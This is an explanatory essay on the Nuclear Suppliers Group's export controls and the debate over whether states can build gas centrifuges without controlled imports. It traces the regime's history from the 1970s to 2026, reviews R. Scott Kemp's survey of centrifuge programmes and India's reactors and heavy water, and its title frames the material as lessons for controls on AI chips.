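# How indigenous development and circumvention weaken the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and what this implies for controls on AI chips

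## What the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls and what success would mean

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an informal association of 48 governments that agree on common conditions for exporting nuclear goods. Its members include the United States, Russia, China and most of industrial Europe. They maintain two lists of controlled goods. The trigger list covers items made specifically for nuclear work, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Members export these only if the buyer's country accepts safeguards, which are inspections and material accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The dual-use list covers goods with ordinary industrial uses that could also serve a weapons programme.

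The group aims to allow civil nuclear trade without helping more states build nuclear weapons. Its record is debatable because several states built weapons, or came close, while the controls were in force. That record is now also relevant to AI chips, whose export the United States has restricted since 2022 with similar lists, licences and end-use checks.

### Two routes to weapons material

A nuclear weapon needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history of the Nuclear Suppliers Group that draws on British archives, identifies the two ways to get it as enriching uranium and reprocessing spent reactor fuel.

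Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Most power reactors burn fuel with 3 to 5 percent, while weapons designers usually want about 90 percent. Enrichment raises the share, today usually with gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium gas molecules by their slight difference in weight. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only a little, so operators link many in series. A plant that makes reactor fuel can make weapons material if its operators rearrange the links or feed the product through again. Enriching natural uranium to 5 percent takes well over half of the separation work needed to reach weapons grade.

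The other route uses a reactor. Uranium-238, which makes up nearly all the rest of natural uranium, absorbs neutrons in the reactor core and turns into plutonium. Reprocessing dissolves the spent fuel in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. Some countries do this for civil purposes, to recycle the plutonium as fuel. A reactor that uses heavy water to slow the neutrons can run on natural uranium, so this route can avoid enrichment. The control lists therefore cover heavy water and the plants that make it, as well as centrifuges.

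The overlap between peaceful and military nuclear technology was clear from the start. The IAEA's safeguards document of 1968, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints, describes peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material. Suppliers could have refused to export any of this technology, but they chose to sell it on conditions, and the regime's history has mostly been a dispute over what those conditions should be.

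### From Article III.2 to the first guidelines

Early nuclear trade had few rules. Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, before the IAEA existed, and the deal carried no safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force from March 1970, set a minimum requirement. Article III.2 bars parties from providing nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. Non-nuclear-weapon states are all those except the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Argentina's ambassador Francisco Tropepi, speaking for the chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, pointed out that the article covers neither technology, such as the design information for a reactor, nor dual-use equipment (*Statement by Ambassador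 Francisco Tropepi*, 2026).

The treaty also left "especially designed or prepared" undefined. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to define it. The Zangger Committee, which now has 39 members, produced the first trigger list, so called because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards. The committee's own history, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026), lists three conditions for exports to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty: no diversion to explosives, IAEA safeguards on the supplied items and the material they produce, and the same terms for any re-export.

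These safeguards applied only to the imported item, so a state could open an imported reactor to inspectors while running a home-built plant they never saw. The alternative, full-scope safeguards, covers all of a state's nuclear material and facilities. Whether to require it became the main dispute of the next two decades.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. McGoldrick, in *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, writes that India had exploited ambiguous language in its agreements with Canada and the United States to use items from both. Other nuclear exports also caused alarm. France was proposing to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and West Germany had agreed to supply sensitive technology to Brazil. France was also building a reactor in Spain without requiring safeguards. Leaving matters to the Zangger Committee was a problem because its work rested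 on the NPT, and neither France nor Spain was then a party to the treaty.

Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, discussed a new forum with his planning staff that July. Washington invited Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan, and the seven governments met in London in 1975. They agreed quickly on a list and on most of the guidelines. A recipient government had to promise not to use imports in explosives, and had to protect them physically. It could not pass them on freely, and could not enrich uranium above 20 percent in a supplied plant without the supplier's consent. Suppliers were to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

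The seven suppliers could not agree on full-scope safeguards. By September 1975, Britain judged that four of them favoured the safeguards and two more would go along if France did. France refused. According to Stewart, its officials regarded the NPT as discriminatory and did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western body that restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. Britain then proposed that any facility handling safeguarded material should itself come under safeguards. American officials doubted that France would accept this, but hoped the idea would look bad enough to push France towards a compromise. It did not, and the IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978, on behalf of fifteen governments, without the full-scope condition.

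### The long gap and the reforms of 1992

By then the group had stopped meeting. After its session of 20 and 21 September 1977, it did not meet in full again until March 1991. This was partly because France argued that further meetings would look to developing countries like suppliers ganging up on them. The other reason was that President Carter cared most about reprocessing, and his administration moved that subject to a separate international study of the fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had in effect shelved the safeguards question.

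For fourteen years, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls had two gaps. The first was that suppliers did not have to insist on full-scope safeguards. McGoldrick recounts that Argentina and Brazil, both outside the NPT, gave lucrative contracts to the suppliers that did not. The second was that nobody coordinated controls on dual-use goods, which diplomats of the 1970s called "grey areas". Pakistan bought such goods in Europe for its centrifuges during these years.

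Stewart argues that if the group had kept meeting, it would probably have become the forum for controlling these goods. That is plausible but hard to test. In October 1978 an official in Britain's Department of Trade still doubted that export controls could prevent proliferation in the case before him, and worried that they would damage ordinary trade. A standing forum would have met the same resistance from other governments.

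Minds changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found a secret weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member. Iraq had bought dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build trigger-list items at home. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use controls, later said that the problem had been familiar for years and that the war created the political support for a quick agreement. France had meanwhile dropped its objection, and it joined the NPT in August 1992.

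The members met in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992 and made full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Most already had a policy of this kind, but British officials noted that the terms had varied and that implementation had been "patchy".

The dual-use list was the bigger innovation. It covered 67 categories of equipment and materials, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. It took effect on 1 January 1993, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a survey by VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification. Members' national interests shaped the list. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, worried that other members would apply the new rules to the United Kingdom and so obstruct purchases for its nuclear weapons.

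Members built two exceptions into the full-scope condition. First, it does not apply to contracts made before 3 April 1992, and for countries that joined the group after that date, it applies only to agreements made after they joined (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008). Second, a supplier may still sell an item essential to the safe operation of an existing facility if safeguards cover that facility. In 2008 the group exempted India from the condition.

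### How a licence decision works

Each government, not the NSG, decides on its own exporters' licence applications under its own law. The United States, for instance, has its own referral list of nuclear dual-use goods. Most of the items on it that need a non-proliferation licence come from the NSG's list, according to the US Code of Federal Regulations.

Suppose a firm in a member state receives an order for turboexpanders, machines that chill a gas by letting it expand. The licensing office first checks the group's two lists. The trigger list covers items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, and its entries are examples of what qualifies. The dual-use list is definitive and covers only items that meet its narrow technical descriptions. Turboexpanders are on the dual-use list, and in 2025 the members changed the temperature range that brings one under control and added helium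 to the gases that count. A firm selling a machine just outside that range does not need a licence under the list, whatever the buyer plans to do with it.

The supplier's government then considers how the item will be used. For a trigger-list item, it must get formal assurances from the recipient's government that the item will be used peacefully and, for the most sensitive goods, will not be passed to a third country without consent. For a dual-use item, more depends on the licensing office's judgement. US officials weigh several factors under another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, including the buyer's assurances, any clandestine procurement by the buyer, earlier refusals, any past diversion of licensed goods and the importing country's record.

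The safeguards condition bars exports of trigger-list items to non-nuclear-weapon states without full-scope safeguards, unless an exception applies. For enrichment and reprocessing plants, the guidelines published in July 2011 (IAEA 2011) also require the recipient to have effective export controls, an agreement with the supplier that provides for safeguards in perpetuity, and adequate physical protection and safety standards. An earlier draft that McGoldrick describes also contained a "black box" rule, under which a buyer would receive enrichment equipment only on terms that kept it from copying the plant, evidently because suppliers feared imitation as much as misuse.

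A government can refuse a licence even when a transfer meets every formal condition. Since 1994, members have also applied the "non-proliferation principle", under which a government authorises a transfer only if it is satisfied that the transfer would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The principle is meant for the rare state that signs the Non-Proliferation Treaty but does not intend to comply with it, as Iraq once did.

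An item that appears on neither list can still need a licence. In 2004 the group adopted a catch-all control, under which members give themselves legal power over unlisted goods that are or may be intended for a weapons programme. This can cover a turboexpander just outside the listed temperature range, but only if somebody knows or suspects what the buyer is doing. The control therefore depends on intelligence, or on an exporter honest and alert enough to report a strange order, whereas a customs officer can apply a list without ever having heard of the buyer.

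If a member government refuses a dual-use export, it notifies the other members so that the buyer cannot simply order from one of them instead. The other members undertake not to approve the same kind of transfer without first consulting the government that refused, but they may still approve the sale after consulting.

### What the group lacks

The guidelines are not based on a treaty. They are voluntary and have legal force only through national legislation. The group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna handles its papers, the United States runs its information system, and Germany hosts its website. The group decides by consensus, so one member can block a change that the other 47 want. McGoldrick notes that it has no means of settling a dispute over what the guidelines mean, or of penalising or expelling a member that breaks them. States outside the group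 may declare that they follow the guidelines, but nobody verifies that they do.

According to the group's account, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, few NPT parties have ever been refused a listed item, and almost all refusals have concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. Members cite this to show that the controls do not hamper honest trade. Outsiders cannot check the claim because the members' exchanges are confidential. Refusals are also a poor measure of effectiveness, since a buyer who expects to be refused may never apply.

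Members agree on amendments to the control lists at each annual plenary meeting, post them on the group's website, and send a consolidated text to the IAEA every three years. The latest consolidation, which covers decisions from 2023 to 2025, appeared on 21 April 2026. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) explains in a May 2026 briefing that each government chooses whether to apply a change after the annual notice or after the IAEA publishes it. Two members can therefore control slightly different goods for as long as three years, and a careful buyer can find the differences by comparing the two versions.

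### Five effects that controls can have

People who call export controls a success or a failure often mean different things. A control can have at least five effects, and the kind of evidence differs for each.

The plainest form of success is refusal, where the buyer does not get the item. Refusals are easy to recognise when they become public, but they prove little about the buyer's nuclear programme as a whole. France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it was cancelling the sale of a reprocessing plant, one of the most sensitive items a supplier can offer, but Pakistan pursued enrichment instead.

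Delay is harder to establish, because it requires estimating how long a programme would have taken without controls. A programme that took twenty years might have taken ten with free access to foreign goods, or it might have taken twenty anyway because of poor management or political hesitation. Delay is useful only if something comes of the time gained, such as a change of government or a negotiated settlement.

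Controls also make a programme harder and more expensive. A buyer who cannot order openly pays middlemen, accepts worse parts, and assigns good engineers to copy equipment they could otherwise have bought. A rich or determined state may be able to bear this burden, so the same controls can end one programme and only hinder another.

An export control can reveal a nuclear programme even when it fails to stop it. British officials worked out from orders for inverters, devices that regulate the current to an electric motor, that Pakistan was building centrifuges. Governments also learn what a buyer is working on, and how far it has got, from licence applications, refusals and salesmen's reports of puzzling orders. This works only if the buyer still shops abroad and officials share what they learn.

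Finally, controls make inspections a condition of trade, which is the trigger list's original purpose. A state that wants foreign reactors or fuel must admit IAEA inspectors, and since 1992 it has had to open all its nuclear facilities to them. This leverage depends on how much the state wants to buy. It also works only when suppliers are willing to sell, and a state they turn away has one less reason to admit inspectors.

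### Broken rules and irrelevant rules

A state can undermine the regime through circumvention, which means getting foreign goods in spite of the controls. Methods range from breaking the law to exploiting gaps in the controls. McGoldrick lists false end-use statements, dummy companies, and purchases through countries with weak controls. Iraq got much of what it needed by buying goods that were on no list. In either case the buyer still depends on foreign industry, so the controls can still have some of the five effects. The item may arrive late and at a high price, and an intelligence service may be watching. Governments can respond with longer lists, more port inspectors, and heavier penalties.

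A state can also make the rules irrelevant through indigenous development, which means building the technology with its own people and industry. If it needs no imports, suppliers have no application to refuse, no order to notice, and no sale to which they could attach inspections. Better enforcement does not help, because nobody is breaking a rule. The controls delay the state and raise its costs only while it is still learning to build the technology.

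Few programmes have relied only on circumvention or only on domestic substitution, the replacement of a denied import with a home-made equivalent. Iraq did both when it imported machines and materials and made the controlled equipment itself. Each extension of the lists since 1992 has pushed buyers further back along the chain of production, from finished components to the machine tools and metals used to make them. At some point the goods become so ordinary that no government could control them without severely damaging its own industry. How much a state can build from such goods, and how quickly, depends mainly on engineering, and the gas centrifuge is the hardest case for the controls.

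## Whether a state can build centrifuges without controlled imports

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and former adviser to the US State Department, doubts that export controls can still keep centrifuges from a state that wants them. He argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) that nearly every state could build a basic gas centrifuge "without foreign assistance or access to export-controllable materials".

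Kemp argues that a state that wants a few weapons needs nothing better than the basic centrifuge, which engineers developed in the 1960s. The machine is no harder to build now than it was then, while engineers, machine tools and technical information have spread to far more countries. In his view, most states could therefore build it with their own people. He adds that a small centrifuge plant is very hard to detect, so other governments may not learn of it in time to respond. Kemp concludes that institutions designed to deny technology will not be enough, and that governments should address the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

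The argument depends heavily on the claims about skill and detection. If only rich countries have the skill, export controls still restrain everyone else. If other governments can detect a plant early, they have time to impose sanctions, negotiate or attack, even if they could not block the equipment.

### Why centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, dropped the centrifuge because its trial machines kept breaking down. It turned to gaseous diffusion, in which engineers combine uranium with fluorine to make a gas and pump it through a porous barrier. Molecules that contain uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they move slightly faster and hit and pass through the barrier more often. Each barrier raises the share of uranium-235 only minutely, so a plant has to repeat the step about a thousand times to reach weapons grade.

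In a lecture at MIT in autumn 2025, Kemp described the resulting plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant was a single building that covered 44 acres. It employed 12,000 people, used three times as much electricity as Detroit and could produce enough material for about 20 weapons a year.

A centrifuge spins the same gas in a cylinder, which presses it against the wall. The heavier molecules crowd closest to the wall, leaving slightly more uranium-235 towards the centre. The gas also circulates along the length of the cylinder, which repeats the separation many times inside one machine. Each centrifuge therefore separates the isotopes far more than a diffusion barrier does, so a plant needs far fewer steps.

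A centrifuge plant also needs much less power than the old diffusion plants. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) puts a typical centrifuge plant at about 160 watts per square metre, roughly what a food-service building uses. Diffusion plants needed about 10,000 watts per square metre to run their compressors.

Companies adopted centrifuges because they are the cheapest way to make reactor fuel, and this makes the technology hard to restrict by agreement. A state with reactors, or plans for them, can say it wants its own fuel supply. But a plant sized to fuel one commercial reactor could make enough weapons material for dozens of bombs a year, and its operators could switch to making that material within days. A diffusion plant would need about a year to switch, according to Kemp's lecture.

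An enrichment plant for weapons can be much smaller than a commercial one. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. In his lecture, Kemp said that a centrifuge plant the size of a school gymnasium could match Oak Ridge's 20 weapons a year. The larger plant would presumably need much better centrifuges, because a gymnasium is far less than 20 times the size of a cafeteria.

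### More machines in place of better ones

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which take account of both the amount of uranium and how far the plant enriches it. A plant's capacity is simple to calculate:

plant output per year = number of machines × output per machine per year

A programme that needs 1,000 units a year could use ten machines that each do 100, or 1,000 crude machines that each do one. In principle, either would produce the same enriched uranium.

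Export controls mainly affect the quality of the centrifuges a state can build. A government that cannot import what a high-performance centrifuge requires can build a larger number of poor ones instead, which weakens the controls. A fuel company could not afford to do this because it has to match its competitors' prices, but a government that wants a small amount of material for a bomb doesn't have to compete on price.

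Using many crude machines in place of a few better ones creates difficulties that the formula leaves out. The state has to make 1,000 machines to a consistent standard, connect them and keep them running. If one machine in ten fails each year, a ten-machine plant needs one replacement a year, while the larger plant needs about two a week. The larger plant also needs more space, power and staff, so more people know about it. Crude machines are better suited to a state that wants a first weapon than to one that wants a large arsenal quickly.

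### What American officials expected

US officials were trying to keep centrifuges from other countries before they had studied how dangerous the technology was. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) reconstructs an early case from declassified documents. In 1954 Brazil's National Research Council secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn about centrifuges. Brazil also openly asked the Allied occupation authorities there to let a German firm build and ship it three machines. The machines would have taken many years to make enough material for one bomb. The State Department still judged the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and the authorities refused it.

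The refusal worked because the United States helped govern the supplier's country, and that arrangement was about to end. Brazil bought centrifuges later in the decade.

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviet Union had held as a prisoner of war, had helped Soviet scientists develop a simple, reliable centrifuge. He briefed American officials in 1957 and rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. The Atomic Energy Commission, the US agency then in charge of nuclear weapons and nuclear power, began to worry about who else might build one. One of its division directors estimated in February 1960 that 20 to 30 other countries had the necessary skills.

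That month, analysts at Union Carbide, the contractor that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, estimated how long different kinds of country would need. They concluded that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult to build". They revised their time estimates in 1964, and both sets appear in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

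| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of US work | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of US work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Brazil, Israel | 6.5 years | 9 years, with some imported equipment | 7 years, with some imported equipment |
| Little industry | Egypt | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Not possible | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

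Between the two studies, the Atomic Energy Commission paid Union Carbide to build centrifuges and link them together, partly to find out how easily other countries could do it. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Kemp's account, a team of at most 15 people took 15 months to master the machine, learn to make every component themselves and run a group of linked centrifuges at 80 percent efficiency.

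The team's success is good evidence that the work needs few people. It is weaker evidence about what an isolated country could do, because the team started from Zippe's proven design and had the resources of Oak Ridge's operator behind it. Union Carbide's analysts knew the team's results when they wrote the 1964 study, yet they lengthened their estimates. The later estimates may be longer partly because they cover the time to a working plant that can supply a weapon. Even so, the team's success did not persuade the analysts that other countries would be quick.

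Kemp cites these once-secret studies, but they support only part of his argument. The analysts thought that industrial countries could succeed alone and that hiding a plant "should present no problem". But they also thought that American know-how would save a country two or three years, that intermediate countries would need some imports, and that the least industrial countries would fail without help. By those estimates, secrecy and export controls in the 1960s could delay many countries and stop some. Kemp does not dispute that controls once worked. He said in an MIT News *3 Questions* interview that the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

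The United States first tried secrecy, reaching an informal agreement with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands in 1960 and 1961 to classify their centrifuge research. British experts objected that enough was already public for a country to build inefficient centrifuges that could still make weapons material. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, also doubted that governments could keep the secret, since a country like Switzerland could develop the machine itself, but he thought the attempt "worth trying". By late 1966, only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. About 15 years after the agreement, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs in the Netherlands.

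### Kemp's survey of centrifuge programmes

Kemp's main evidence is the history of about twenty national centrifuge programmes (his article counts twenty countries, while the MIT News interview gives 21 programmes). He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations. His main result, according to Nextgov's news report *Expert* (2014), is that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now reach that level.

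In his 2025 lecture, Kemp put the average development time at about 24 months. Australia's programme was the slowest on his list, at about six years. It never employed more than six people, and none of them had worked on enrichment or high-speed rotating machinery before.

*Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a sympathetic review of the survey by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports that thirteen of the twenty states built their facilities without outside help. Nextgov's figure of fourteen counts countries that managed with few resources, which is a different test because the size of a country's team doesn't show whether it had a foreign blueprint.

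It also matters what counts as help. According to Jenkins's summary, the required information has long been public, so a team that began with published foreign research could count as unassisted even though it would have skipped some of the hardest work. That definition is fair for judging whether export controls could have stopped the programme, because a licensing office cannot withdraw a published report, but it overstates what a country's engineers could invent for themselves.

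Some of the clearest successes came from countries that were already industrial. The MIT interviewer named Italy and Sweden among the states that developed the technology independently, and Kemp's favourite example is Australia. Union Carbide's analysts had put Sweden in their most advanced category. Kemp therefore has to infer what a poor country can do from how little the programmes used and how old the technology now is. The inference is reasonable for a middle-income country with good universities and a machine-tool industry, which today has better equipment than Swedish engineers had in the 1960s, but much less secure for a country that has neither.

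The survey also includes only countries that tried. Governments that expected to fail, or expected their suppliers to refuse them, may never have started a programme. The survey's success rate will therefore overstate the chances of a country picked at random.

### From a working machine to a working plant

Kemp's average of 24 months covers research and development up to a centrifuge good enough to use in a plant, but not building the plant. Union Carbide's estimates of five to nine years included building the plant, which accounts for some of the gap between the figures.

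Linking centrifuges is a separate engineering problem. Union Carbide's analysts wrote in 1960 that they knew of nobody who had run even two connected machines, though they expected a solution. Their colleagues then solved the problem on a small scale. Running a large plant for years is harder still. Kemp told his students that Japan built a large enrichment capacity, almost all of which broke after a while because its engineers kept repeating a mistake. He said that Brazil had similar trouble.

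Kemp can answer that a weapons plant does not have to be commercially viable, because it needs to produce only a fairly small amount of material and its owner can tolerate breakdowns that would bankrupt a fuel company. This is a good answer for a state that wants one or two bombs. But even Japan, one of the world's most capable manufacturing countries, had difficulties, which suggests that a weaker state relying on many crude machines could lose a lot of time between its first good prototype and its first useful output. The development times in Kemp's survey are best read as covering only the shortest part of the job.

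### Skills that do not travel

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the centrifuge's history. He argues that access to a technology is not enough. Much of what engineers know is tacit, meaning they learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. A state also needs an organisation that can experiment and correct its own mistakes. States that lack these things often seek a shortcut by buying technology abroad, then struggle to use it.

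Montgomery's main example is Khan's network, which supplied designs and parts to other countries. He points out that, by Kemp's own estimates, Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge from Khan's stolen plans, while programmes that developed a simple machine at home took two years on average. Montgomery believes the spread of these designs slowed proliferation overall, because the recipients got poor technology and their purchases exposed their programmes.

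The comparison poses problems for both men's arguments. It supports Kemp's claim that a simple home-made machine is the quicker route. But if that route is so easy, it is strange that several of the states most interested in weapons bought foreign designs and parts. Montgomery argues that they lacked confidence in their own industry and wanted quick results. They may have underestimated their abilities, or they may have been right that they could not do what Sweden had done.

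Kemp accepts that organisation matters. He told MIT News that a state must know how to run a research programme, that their own institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that export controls can make such weaknesses worse. He expects this to stop only "a small subset" of future programmes. Montgomery cites research suggesting that non-military personal dictatorships pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. If so, badly run states may make up a large share of the countries that want a bomb, even if they are a small share of all countries, and controls would be more useful than Kemp allows.

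North Korea is poor and isolated, yet MIT News reported that Kemp had found signs that it was making centrifuges itself, which suggests that a state can build them without controlled imports.

### Whether other governments would notice

Even a slow programme can succeed if nobody finds it. Wood and colleagues argue that a small centrifuge plant can look like any other industrial building and gives off too little heat for infrared cameras to detect. It also leaks so little gas that inspectors could detect the leak only if they already knew roughly where to look.

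Western intelligence has a poor record of detecting centrifuge programmes. By Kemp's count, Libya's programme went undetected for 16 years and China's for about 21. American intelligence took 34 years after the first Soviet centrifuge plant to conclude officially that the Soviet Union had one. North Korea began work around 1984 and disclosed its programme 26 years later.

Some of these figures make hiding a plant look easier than it is. Except in the Soviet case, the count generally starts when the programme began and there was little to find. Kemp describes North Korea's early work as tinkering and says Libya's programme moved so slowly that it produced few contacts for anyone to notice. A state that worked faster would probably attract more attention.

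Western governments learned of Iran's centrifuge programme around 1991, about six years after it began, because they were watching people who also worked with Pakistan. A state that made everything at home would have had fewer foreign contacts through which it could be discovered.

Detection may nevertheless be improving. Montgomery writes that heat from a building probably led analysts to Kangson, a suspected secret enrichment site in North Korea. This is a single, uncertain case, but it conflicts with the claim that infrared imaging cannot find such plants.

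Nextgov reports that Kemp still thinks export controls are useful for limiting the spread of better centrifuges and for blocking other routes to a bomb. According to Jenkins, Kemp also thinks controls make a state develop the technology itself and spend time finding and fixing its own faults. The delay can be substantial. Union Carbide's analysts estimated that American know-how alone would save two or three years, and a state with weak industry or a badly run programme could lose far more time.

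## Making denied technology at home: India, Iraq, North Korea and Iran

India, Iraq, North Korea and Iran all built nuclear technology that foreign suppliers would not sell them, or would sell only if they accepted inspections. Most of it was worse than the foreign equivalent. The programmes differ in how long the work took, how much the state still had to import, and whether it would have built its own technology anyway.

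### India's reactors and heavy water

When India exploded its nuclear device in May 1974, it was still building power reactors with Canadian help. Kakodkar worked on the device's explosion and later chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission. In *How India's autonomous pursuit helped it gain nuclear capability against all odds* (2024), he recalls that Canada withdrew from the two reactors at Rajasthan after the explosion. The United States stopped supplying enriched uranium for the two American-built reactors at Tarapur.

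India could carry on partly because, ten years earlier, it had chosen a reactor that needs no enriched fuel. According to the World Nuclear Association's industry survey *Nuclear Power in India*, India adopted the pressurised heavy-water reactor in 1964. This type holds its fuel in many pressure tubes instead of one heavy steel vessel, which suited the engineering industry India had at the time.

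The first Rajasthan reactor, a joint project with Canada, started up in 1972. The second did not supply power until November 1980. India then built two reactors of its own near Madras, based on the Canadian design, and connected them to the grid in 1983 and 1985. In August 1980 the government told the Rajya Sabha (1980), the upper house of parliament, that Indian firms now made most of the equipment for nuclear power stations.

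Until the mid-1990s, the reactors' capacity factors (actual output as a share of the maximum possible) were among the lowest in the world, which the World Nuclear Association attributes to the technical difficulties of isolation. They reached 60 percent in 1995 and 85 percent in 2001–02, more than a quarter of a century after the cut-off. The reactors were also small. India was still completing 220-megawatt units in 2011, and it connected its first 700-megawatt unit in January 2021. The two reactors it has imported from Russia, under a deal signed with the Soviet Union in 1988, produce over 900 megawatts each.

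Heavy water held India back more than the reactors did. Each Madras reactor needed about 250 tons to start. India's heavy-water plants had a combined capacity of more than 300 tons a year, but according to Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986), public records showed that they had never made more than 50 tons a year before 1984–85. Three of the plants drew their gas from fertiliser factories, so trouble at a factory could also stop the plant it supplied. In July 1982 a minister told the Rajya Sabha (1982) that the first Madras reactor was waiting for heavy water.

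India could have bought the heavy water openly, but suppliers would have required it to accept inspections of the reactors and keep their plutonium out of weapons. It started both Madras reactors and a research reactor, Dhruva, without inspections. The Foreign Policy article used India's known production, imports and losses to calculate that, by 1985, India was 293 tons short of heavy water that it could legally use in uninspected reactors. Errors in the estimates could explain about 60 tons at most. India had therefore either diverted inspected heavy water or secretly imported some, probably from China. India and China denied the secret import, and India also denied any diversion.

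Later evidence supports the charge of secret imports. The Wisconsin Project's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water* uses shipping declarations, company audits and diplomatic cables to describe secret deliveries of Chinese, Soviet and Norwegian heavy water through a West German broker, Alfred Hempel. India still denied them. The Norwegian deliveries have the best independent support, because Norway confronted India with official Romanian records showing that 12.5 tons had reached India through Romania in 1986.

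India's auditor estimated in 1988 that the country had made about 190 tons of heavy water from 1978 through 1986. At that rate, it would have needed more than ten years to fill one Madras reactor. India increased production by building more plants and learning to run them. The Heavy Water Board, which operates the plants, lists three that opened between 1987 and 1991. The Wisconsin Project estimated that by the mid-1990s India was making 366 tons a year, enough to fill a Madras reactor in about eight months. India also agreed to sell 100 tons to South Korea. But one of the older plants, at Talcher, had made only about 10 tons by 1994, when it closed for lack of gas.

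India never became self-sufficient in nuclear fuel. In *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko trace its search for enriched uranium for Tarapur. France replaced the United States as supplier until 1991, when it decided to sell only to states with full-scope safeguards. China agreed to supply fuel in 1995 but stopped after India's 1998 weapons tests. Russia then agreed in 2000 to provide about 58 tonnes, claiming the exception for reactor safety, over objections from almost every other member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India also ran short of natural uranium, which reduced its reactors' output between 2008 and 2010.

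### Whether denial caused India's self-reliance

Critics of export controls often argue that refusing to sell a technology pushes the buyer into making it. Kakodkar makes this argument about India, writing that denial "considerably delayed" nuclear power but strengthened the country's pursuit of its own programme. He is not neutral, since he helped to run that programme, but his admission of delay is more credible because it doesn't flatter the institution he led.

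Many of India's main decisions to develop its own nuclear technology came before May 1974, which weakens the case that denial caused them. India's Department of Atomic Energy settled the basic design of a research reactor, Apsara, in July 1955, and Indian engineers built it in just over a year. In 1967, according to SME Times, the department set up a division to develop Indian skill in designing power stations and to have Indian industry make the components.

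The same is true of heavy water. Work on the Tuticorin plant began in September 1971, according to the Heavy Water Board's *Heavy Water Plant (Tuticorin)*. *Production of heavy water in India* (1973), a conference paper from India's main atomic research centre, reported on several plants under construction fourteen months before the explosion.

India's plan to use thorium is another example. India has large quantities of this metal, which a reactor can turn into fuel. The World Nuclear Association attributes the plan partly to trade bans, but Kakodkar credits it to Homi Bhabha, the founder of India's nuclear programme, who died in 1966, before the bans began. The idea therefore came before the bans, though they may have given India a reason to persist with it.

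India had expected to learn from foreign partners first rather than work alone. The Wisconsin Project's *India* records that French companies helped build the Baroda and Tuticorin heavy-water plants, and that all of India's plutonium-making reactors and heavy-water plants follow foreign designs. Without the 1974 explosion, India would probably have imported and copied foreign designs for longer and had better reactors sooner.

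Denial also changed opinion inside India. Sood (2018) writes in *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes* that early cooperation with foreigners had given Indian scientists the confidence to continue alone after 1974. A group within the nuclear establishment came to treat autonomy as an article of faith and any suggestion of using foreign technology as heresy. Autonomy was already Indian policy, but the cut-off made this group much harder to argue against.

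India's behaviour after the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it in 2008 is harder to interpret. In 2017 the cabinet approved ten more Indian-designed reactors, although India could by then buy foreign ones. This could mean that India had always wanted its own reactors, or that decades of denial had created an industry with a strong interest in more orders. The choice was also partly constrained, because India's liability law discouraged foreign firms from selling reactors there after 2010.

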